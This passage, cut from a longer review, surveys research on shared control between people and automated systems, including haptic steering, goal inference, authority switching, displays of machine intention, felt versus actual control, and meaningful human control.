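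Conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent with the new controller, and drivers used 3.2 times less torque than with the old one, but they did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying. It followed the path of an "average driver" calculated from the same 16 people, so it might suit other drivers less well. The drivers and the controller also shared the goal of getting round the bend, so the experiment tested only conflicts over how to do it.

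When the user and the system have different goals, a motor can reduce the conflict by becoming less stiff. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) simulates a driver and a system with opposing intentions. At a fixed stiffness, their commands cancel and the wheel hardly moves. When the motor softens in response to the driver, the wheel turns and the disagreement is much smaller. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) also varied the stiffness during the drive, and noted that designers usually keep it constant.

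George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, tested what happens when the automation makes a dangerous steering error. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic in a simulator at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, controlling only the steering. During every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The driver and the steering motor shared control of the wheel on half of these drives and traded control on the rest. When control was traded, the motor switched off if the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and it came back gradually once the driver had eased off for a second.

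With haptic sharing, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. The average conflict between the driver's and motor's torques did not differ reliably between the modes, but sharing seems to have helped drivers correct the error earlier. The reaction times call for some caution because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode, but this doesn't affect the time to collision.

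Drivers also felt less understood by the car when the torques opposed each other more. The car followed a prerecorded path and had no model of their intentions, so low conflict can make drivers feel understood even when the car does not understand them.

### Guessing what the person wants

A machine could avoid many disagreements if it knew the person's goal. The software for Collier's robot arm had this information from the start, but most assistive robots have to infer it from the person's inputs. They commonly do so with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each goal *g* after an input *u*:

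$$p(g \mid u) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\,p(g')}$$

Suppose a robot arm could be heading for a mug on the left or a phone on the right, and the software starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The person pushes the joystick slightly left. According to the software's model, people make this push 60 per cent of the time when they want the mug and 30 per cent of the time when they want the phone. Then

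$$p(\text{mug} \mid u) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A second reading of the same push raises the probability to 0.8, and a fifth raises it to 0.97.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, examined a popular algorithm of this kind by asking what it is like to operate. They rewrote the update in logarithms. If ℓ is the logarithm of a goal's probability and *v* is the evidence from the latest input, then, apart from a scaling term,

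$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + v_t$$

If the person holds the joystick still, the software adds the same evidence to its running total at every reading, and its confidence grows without limit. In the example, each reading doubles the odds in favour of the mug, so ten readings bring them to 1,024 to 1.

An early wrong guess can grow in the same way. Suppose the person wants the phone but first pushes left to get round a vase. The software counts every reading as fresh evidence for the mug, although all the readings come from a single decision. By the time the arm has passed the vase, the software has made the mug its almost certain estimate. The person now pushes right, but each reading only halves the odds, so the arm keeps heading for the mug until the new readings have cancelled the old ones. The effort needed to change the estimate is proportional to the effort that created it. The original algorithm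 assumed that people would not change their goals.

As a remedy, Aronson and Short propose letting old evidence fade:

$$\ell_t = k\,\ell_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

With *k* at 0.8, the odds in the example cannot exceed 32 to 1. The table shows how many readings to the right it then takes to make the phone the more likely goal.

| Readings to the left | Readings to the right needed, without fading | With *k* = 0.8 |
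|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 100 | 101 | 4 |

They did not test the change on users. Old evidence fades even while the person pauses, so the machine may stop helping someone who has been clear about the goal. A low *k* also makes the estimate more sensitive to a slip of the hand.

Fading can't help when the person's goal isn't on the software's list. In open space, the algorithm moves the arm towards the average position of the listed goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the mug and the phone are 60 centimetres apart and the mug has a probability of 0.8, this point lies 12 centimetres from the mug. The joystick moves the point, and the arm follows. The point always stays on the line between the mug and the phone, so someone who wants a glass on the far side of the phone can't reach it whichever way they push.

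The machine therefore acts on its own estimate and uses the person's input only as evidence. The person can see the arm but not the probabilities or the point the arm is heading for. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car whose speed can be changed only through cruise control. They suggest this may be why people remain dissatisfied with such systems even when the systems perform better, and why they particularly dislike versions that don't mix in their raw command.

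### Giving control to one party at a time

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching authority as a special case of blending in which α is either 0 or 1. A car that follows one plan throughout won't turn 2.5 degrees left into the crate. But if authority switches several times a second, the car's path will again lie between the two plans.

Repeated switching is a practical problem for remotely operated robots. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, studied robots that either the operator or an AI agent could take over at any time. The two sometimes repeatedly overrode each other, which the researchers call conflict for control. An existing controller, EMICS, contributed to this because it switched control when the robot's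 motion differed greatly from what a route planner would have done. An operator who slowed down to inspect something could therefore trigger a switch, just as one who drove badly would.

The new controller, HierEMICS, also uses a webcam to estimate from the operator's head position whether they are attending to the screen, and Bayesian inference to estimate where they want to go. It applies a ranked list of rules, and the first that fits decides:

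- If the operator isn't attending and the robot is moving under manual control, the AI agent takes over.
- If the operator is exploring a place of interest, they keep control, even if the robot is far from the planner's route.
- Otherwise, control switches when the error is large, unless the robot is reversing.

Thirteen people each used both controllers to search a simulated disaster site, with a second mental task to distract them.

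| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Switches of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

Ten of the 13 participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. The paper reports a non-significant p-value of 0.23 for collisions, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023. Completion time and overall workload did not differ reliably.

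Operators who had collisions with EMICS mostly blamed the struggle for control. This is plausible, because a robot in a narrow space can easily hit something when two drivers keep interrupting each other. But HierEMICS added information about attention and intention at once, so the experiment can't show which helped. It also can't show whether switching is better than blending, because both controllers switched. A robot could use both methods, because the blending controller with α at 0.5 can run in the background until the operator or the robot activates it.

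With switching, whoever holds control decides everything until the next switch. The operators could read the current mode on the screen, which is clearer than having their commands blended with the system's in proportions they can't see. But a wrong estimate can have a more abrupt effect. If the system misclassifies a glance at the map as inattention from the webcam image, the operator loses all control of the robot at once.

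Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, object that blending requires the person to provide input at every moment, which is tiring over a long task. They calculate when taking over is worth the trouble. Let *D* be how much better the person is expected to do than the machine from now on, *H* the cost of the effort of taking over, and *p* the probability that the override succeeds. The person should override when

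$$pD \ge H$$

If the effort counts as a loss of 2 units, the person must be expected to do at least 4 units better when *p* is 0.5, or at least 2.5 units better when *p* is 0.8. The full rule also allows a handover by mutual consent, which is the only way the machine can get control when the person already has it.

In a simulated task of holding a small drone at a set height, this rule produced a lower cost than leaving either party in control throughout. However, it assumes that the person and the machine are minimising the same cost. It can therefore help partners who agree on the goal to share work, but it is of little use when a driver wants to take the exit and the car is set to stay on the motorway.

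### Detecting a conflict and giving way

A system can also monitor for disagreement and respond before it becomes a struggle. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) describes a lane-keeping system that estimates how much it and the driver each contribute to the car's movement, using the torque each applies and the car's sideways speed. During a lane change, the driver's torque moves the car sideways while the system's torque opposes that movement. The system treats this as a sign of inconsistent intentions and reduces its assistance. Drivers could change lanes smoothly, and lane keeping improved significantly.

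Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, a paper led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, go further and change the machine's goal. Their conflict index has two main ingredients. One measures how far the two commands point in opposite directions, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The other measures how unequal the efforts are:

$$\phi_{\text{mag}} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert u_h\rVert - \lVert u_a\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert u_h\rVert + \lVert u_a\rVert}$$

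where *u_h* is the human's command and *u_a* the automation's. For the driver and the system at the crate, opposition is 1 and the mismatch in effort is 5/15, or about 0.33. With the paper's settings, these combine into a conflict index *c* of about 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the machine then moves its goal *r_a* a little closer to the human's goal *r_h*:

$$r_a \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,r_a + \lambda\,r_h, \qquad \lambda = 0.02\,c$$

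In a severe conflict, each step therefore closes about 2 per cent of the remaining gap. At 40 steps a second, as in the simulation, the gap would halve in roughly 0.9 seconds.

Varga and colleagues simulated a point moving across a plane, with the human's and the machine's goals 0.6 units apart and their commands weighted equally. When the machine did not yield, the two pushed against each other indefinitely. Allowing it to yield moved its goal to the human's, and both commands died away. The paper reports that the conflict index then fell to zero, but the printed formula would give a high index when neither party pushes, so the formula may be missing a minus sign.

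There was no human in the simulation, and the machine was given the human's goal. A real system would have to infer that goal and could yield towards one the person never had. Under this rule, the person prevails even when they are mistaken, for example about whether the next lane is clear. The machine would need an independent check on whether the person's goal was safe before giving way.

Rules that adapt to the person carry another risk, because the machine's behaviour affects the measurements they rely on. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) gives the example of a system that adjusts its help to keep a pilot's workload within limits. If faulty assistance disturbs the aircraft, the pilot's workload changes, the limits adapt to the disturbed flight, and the system may keep allowing the assistance that caused the disturbance. As with the runaway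 estimate of a goal, the system adapts to a signal without accounting for its source.

One solution is to run a model of the same pilot flying the same aircraft without assistance, and to use it to set limits on the pilot's workload. A filter then changes the automation's command as little as possible while keeping the workload within those limits and the real flight close to the modelled one. Switching the assistance off always meets these conditions, so the pilot prevails if the automation's commands become unsafe. In simulations of an F-16 following a set pitch angle, the limits did not drift when the assistance was unsafe.

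The method depends on its model of the pilot and assumes that this pilot can fly the aircraft stably alone. At Nagoya, switching off the autopilots did not restore control, because the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it. Such a filter would have had to act before the aircraft was so far out of trim.

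## Does showing the machine's intention restore control or only the feeling of it?

An arbitration rule settles a disagreement between a person and a machine after it has begun. If the machine showed what it was about to do, the person might settle the disagreement earlier. Drivers on the Volvo test track expected the car to avoid the rubbish bag. If the windscreen had shown the car's planned path running straight through the bag, some of them might have steered in time.

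Displaying the machine's intention makes the machine more predictable, which may be enough to make people feel more in control. It increases their actual control only if they can also act on what they see. Researchers have mostly studied the feeling of control.

### A message before the manoeuvre

In Berberian's flight experiment, participants felt less in control each time the system took over another step. Two of the researchers later studied a possible remedy with Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. The team tested whether people accept a system more, feel more in control and perform better when they know what it will do next.

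Participants in two experiments supervised a simulated aircraft. Before the system avoided a conflict, the screen showed the word "AVOID" with an arrow, and a mark on a circle showed the direction the system had selected. Pagliari and colleagues, who reproduce this display, classify the message as a proximal intention. Participants could see that the aircraft was about to turn and which way, but not why the system had selected that direction.

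The messages improved acceptance and performance, but their effect on felt control is less clear. In their abstract, Le Goff and colleagues present only those two benefits as demonstrated, and suggest that the approach could help "maintain a high level of sense of control". Pagliari and colleagues later credited the messages with increasing the sense of control. Berberian is an author of both papers, so the later account is well informed but not independent.

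Pagliari and colleagues also take the study to show that information about proximal intentions, not just motor intentions, raises felt control. But Le Goff and colleagues set out to test whether advance information helps, not which level of intention helps most.

A message that arrives before the action could make people feel more in control in two ways. It gives them a prediction to compare with what happens, as in the comparator model. It may also make choosing the action feel easier, and people tend to feel more in control of actions they select easily. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which a cue too brief to notice pointed towards or away from the response people were about to make. The cue made no difference to felt control when the action had its usual effect, but when the effect was unexpected, people felt more in control if the cue had matched their response.

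If messages from a machine work the same way, they might increase an operator's feeling of control most when something unexpected happens, which is when the operator most needs to notice a loss of control. This is only a guess, because the participants given hidden cues performed the actions themselves, while a supervisor mostly watches.

An earlier experiment found that people's felt control did not depend on whether they could see the automation's intention. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes a video game in which people helped a semi-automatic robot reach a target without hitting obstacles. The robot could do this alone, but people could adjust its speed and direction if they thought it was doing badly. They had 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority. In some conditions, the screen also showed the automation's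 commanded speed and direction, along with a detection signal. Felt control depended on people's share of authority and on how well the task went.

The researchers called this experiment preliminary. If felt control did rise in Le Goff's experiment, the person's role may explain why the results differ. Someone already helping to steer a robot can see where it is heading, so a display of its commands adds little. A supervisor waiting for an aircraft to turn has less information about what it will do.

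### When the system shows how sure it is

An operator can know what a system will do next without knowing whether its choice is correct. Vantrepotte and co-workers therefore displayed the system's confidence, its estimate of how likely its choice was to be correct. In their first experiment, reported in *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, participants had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and viewed the system more favourably when it displayed its confidence.

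Those results came from a well-calibrated system. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) varied how reliable the system was. They recruited 40 people and analysed the data from 34. On each trial, a cloud of dots drifted left or right among other dots for 0.8 seconds, and the participant pressed an arrow key to avoid it. Participants chose the key themselves on free trials, but had to press the key the system selected on forced trials. On half the trials, the screen showed the system's confidence in each direction.

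The experiment used three versions of the system. On average, the low-reliability version was worse at the task than the participants, the medium one was about as good and the high-reliability one was better. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. The more they underestimated it, the stronger the binding. The paper gives the averages for trials that showed the system's confidence, and the averages for the other trials can be calculated from its overall averages.

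| Reliability of the system | Shortening with confidence shown | Shortening without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 184 ms | 134 ms |
| High | 121 ms | 134 ms |

The system's reliability clearly affected binding only when the screen showed the system's confidence. If binding measures felt control, people who could see that confidence felt most in control when the system was least reliable.

Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted stronger binding with a less reliable system, because people have to put more effort into a task when they can't depend on the help. But elsewhere in the paper they describe a hypothesis that lower reliability would weaken the sense of agency and reduce acceptance. Because they give both predictions, the result only weakly supports the theory.

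Their abstract also reports a stronger sense of agency with the more explicable system, but the effect was not general. Averaged over all three versions, the shortening works out at about 150 milliseconds with confidence shown and 138 without, a difference the analysis did not find reliable.

The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, because of a known problem with ratings in which people who have just said they felt in control may then call the system acceptable to be consistent. But without those ratings, the researchers had no check on what binding was measuring. They suggest that it reflected the resources people thought they should invest in the task, which is closer to effort than to control.

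Acceptance followed a different pattern. Average usefulness scores were 45 for the low-reliability system, 55 for the medium and 67 for the high. Showing confidence raised the overall score from 54 to 59. It also raised satisfaction, but reliably only for the worst system. That may be reasonable, since a poor system is easier to work with if the screen marks its doubtful choices. It also means a manufacturer could make people more satisfied with a poor system by adding a display.

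The display helped people choose correctly on free trials, where they were right 82 per cent of the time with it and 79 per cent without it, though the improvement was statistically reliable only for the high-reliability system. On forced trials, it helped them judge the system. When they could see the system's confidence, their agreement with its choices followed its reliability on both easy and hard trials, but without the display this happened mostly on easy trials. Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, where the display did not reliably improve people's choices.

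### Which intentions should a machine explain?

Pagliari and colleagues build a broader proposal on this kind of work, borrowing from research on how people act together. Engineers who try to make AI explainable have often relied on their own intuition about what a good explanation is, and haven't always tested whether it helps anyone do anything. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that an explanation should convey the machine's intention at one or more of Pacherie's three levels, depending on what the user needs, and include a measure of confidence.

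The evidence they cite differs greatly from level to level. The driving examples in this table are invented.

| Level of intention | What a car might display | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | "Staying on the motorway to avoid the roadworks" | None yet; they call for experiments |
| Proximal | "Moving left now, behind the van" | Le Goff's "AVOID" message |
| Motor | The steering angle for the next second | Robot hands that carry out decoded human movements |

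In the robot-hand studies, a brain–computer interface decoded the movement a person intended and sent it to a humanoid robot's hand. People felt agency over the hand, and even felt that it belonged to them. But the intention passed from the person to the machine, so these studies don't show that people feel in control when they see what the machine intends.

The distal level is probably the most important for a supervisor, who rarely needs to know the next steering angle but may badly need to know that the car won't take the exit. *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Berberian co-supervised, examines the content and format of such explanations using a hierarchical model of intentions.

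Pagliari and colleagues also recommend showing the options that the system rejected, as Vantrepotte's display did by giving a confidence value for each direction. An operator who sees 52 against 48 has more reason to look again than one who sees 95 against 5. Pagliari and colleagues leave open how many alternatives a person can use before the extra information becomes a hindrance.

The last part of the proposal is that explanations increase felt control, which in turn makes people accept the system. Vantrepotte's later results fit this poorly. People accepted the most reliable system most, yet showed the weakest binding with it. Either something other than felt control made them accept the system, or binding did not measure felt control, in which case the experiment can't test the proposal's causal claim.

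### The same display without an override

The main objection to displays of intention is that they can make people feel more in control without giving them any more power over the outcome. Suppose an automated system makes the right choice on a share *q* of occasions. When it is about to make a mistake, the person recognises this from the display with probability *n* and can still reverse it with probability *r*. If the person never overrides a correct choice, the share of good outcomes is

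$$G = q + (1 - q)\,n\,r$$

With *q* at 0.8, *n* at 0.9 and an override that always works, 98 per cent of outcomes are good. If the override doesn't work, or the message appears too late to use it, *r* is zero and the figure is 80 per cent, the same as with no display. The person sees the same messages and can predict the machine equally well in both cases. If felt control depends only on prediction, the person should therefore feel equally in control in both, even though they can change the outcome only in the first.

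In Vantrepotte's forced trials, participants saw how confident the system was but couldn't override it, and had to press the key it had chosen. Their binding was about as strong as on free trials with the same display. Without the display, binding was stronger on forced trials (156 milliseconds) than on free ones (121), so having a choice didn't strengthen it.

Binding can occur even when a computer performs the action. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli et al., 2026), participants judged the timing of tones that followed computer-generated key presses. Binding appeared as long as they had access to the immediate effect of the computer's action. Brain recordings suggested that this binding depended on later cognitive processes, whereas agency over one's own actions relied partly on predictions from the motor system. People who doubt that binding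 measures agency could fairly cite this as further evidence.

The objection is stronger when it rests on ratings, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets binding. The best direct evidence comes from Nakashima and Kumada, whose participants felt slightly more in control of a circle that flashed when they pressed a key, even though the key press didn't stop it. This result shows that a change to a display can raise felt control while actual control stays at zero, although a flash doesn't convey an intention. Felt control also differed from actual control in Wen's dot game, which used hidden corrections, and in Fribourg's experiment, which used a shared avatar.

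A display can still inform people's decisions when they have a choice to make. People made better choices with Vantrepotte's confidence display when they were free to choose and the system was good.

### Can an illusion of control keep operators alert?

Pagliari and colleagues accept that felt control can be illusory and say such illusions are common when people work with automated systems. They partly defend these illusions because people who only supervise a machine tend to drift "out of the loop", where they are slow to detect faults and struggle to take over. If feeling in control keeps them engaged, an illusion might make the whole system safer. Nakashima and Kumada give a similar reason for wanting to raise felt control in automated tasks.

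Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Pagliari and colleagues cite studies in which people monitored events under their own control well but paid little attention to other events, and better remembered things they had felt agency over. People's brains also responded less to the consequences of their actions when their sense of agency was lower. Other work links the feeling of control to motivation and willingness to make an effort.

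Most of this evidence doesn't test an illusion of control, though. Even if people pay attention to events they control, they might not pay attention to events they only seem to control, especially after a few hours in which their actions made no difference. A proper test would increase operators' sense of control without changing their actual control, then measure whether they noticed an automation failure sooner than operators without the illusion.

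Nakashima and Kumada's experiment included the illusion but no such failure. Because the key usually did nothing, the researchers calculated where the circle would have stopped if each press had applied the brake. For five of the 24 participants, the average position in at least one condition was more than 300 pixels from the goal. The researchers suspected that these people weren't following the instruction to stop the circle near the goal. It isn't clear whether they had realized that precision was pointless or had never tried, but either way the flashing circle had not ensured that they took the task seriously.

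Pagliari and colleagues use the Volvo experiment to illustrate disengagement. The drivers' mistaken expectations explain the result at least as well, and a stronger feeling of control would not have corrected those expectations. A display that showed the car's real limits might have corrected them, even if it made the drivers feel less in control.

An illusion of control also creates a moral problem that better attention wouldn't remove. People rely partly on their sense of agency to decide what they are responsible for. An operator who wrongly believes they were in control may accept blame for an accident they couldn't have prevented, and a manufacturer could encourage this by installing buttons that do nothing. The operator may also spend the last seconds before a collision using a control that doesn't work instead of warning somebody.

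Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that explanation can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. In recommendation systems, for instance, explanations can make people more satisfied and also more easily persuaded. They say an explanation should do more than look convincing enough for operators to accept whatever the algorithm proposes.

A more honest way to pursue the same benefit is to leave the operator some real influence. Drawing on Ueda's tracking experiment, Pagliari and colleagues suggest that letting operators contribute slightly to an automated task might preserve their sense of agency while the machine still provides the greatest improvement in performance. The movements of Ueda's participants did have some effect, but they didn't know about the automation, so the suggestion needs testing with people who do.

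### Meaningful human control

If felt control is an unreliable guide, designers need another standard. One candidate is meaningful human control, the principle that people should remain in control of automated systems and morally responsible for what they do. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
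- **Tracing:** It is possible to trace responsibility for the system's behaviour to at least one person.

The operator may not be the only relevant person. A car might respond to the reasons of its driver, its engineers or the officials who set the traffic rules. If a driver starts to pull out in front of a motorcycle and the car resists, it may be responding to a reason that the driver would share after a moment's thought. Meaningful human control therefore differs from the operator's actual control, and a system can have more of one and less of the other.

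A message such as "AVOID" does not by itself improve tracking. If the pilot has a good reason to turn left and the system is going to turn right, the message tells the pilot about the turn but doesn't make the system respond to that reason. The message may help with tracing, because a pilot who knew about the turn and could have stopped it has a clearer share of the responsibility. If the pilot couldn't have stopped it, the message shows only that they were aware of it.

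Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work with. The system must operate only within conditions, including moral ones, that people have defined. The people and the system must have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. People must have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Each of the system's actions must be linked to at least one person who is aware of their responsibility. Displays of intention mainly serve the second property. People and a system can have compatible representations even when the people lack the ability or authority to control the outcome.

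George and colleagues based the questions in their overtaking experiment, where the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, on these properties. After each automated drive, the 24 drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including some about whether they had enough control, whether they and the car had understood each other, and whether they had felt responsible. The researchers then compared these ratings with what the drivers had done.

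Drivers reported more control on drives where they reacted more slowly (p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The ratings also had no reliable relation to how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. The researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between ratings and behaviour, the one between opposing torques and feeling misunderstood by the car.

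Complacency could explain the result on reaction time, since people who feel in control may relax. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control and also tended to rate their control higher. But their statistical model already accounted for the difference between the two modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control. If so, a driver who corrects the error early with a slight movement has more actual control but is less aware of it.

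Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told them beforehand that they needed to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible. George and colleagues find this troubling because drivers may accept responsibility even when the car's design makes it hard to fulfil. They also state that perceived control does not show that a system is under meaningful human control.

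They recommend that cars communicate their intentions through touch, sight or sound. In support of this, several of their drivers said that gentle forces on the wheel helped them understand what the car was doing. But the experiment did not compare a car that displayed its plan with one that didn't. Haptic shared control conveys the machine's intention through the same wheel the driver uses to resist the machine, so its advantages can't be credited to the information alone.

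The same problem arises with AI agents that list the steps they are about to take and ask the user to approve them. An approval button might make users feel strongly in control, but their actual control depends on whether they can spot a bad step and stop or change it. An experiment could plant errors in some of the plans and independently vary whether users can see the plan and whether they can change it. The researchers would record how much control users said they had and how many of the planted errors they stopped.

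Vantrepotte's experiment had much of this structure, since it varied both the display and the freedom to choose. But it measured the feeling of control only through binding, and each trial involved a single choice between left and right. An agent's plan may run to dozens of steps, and a user who is shown the whole plan may approve it after checking very little of it.
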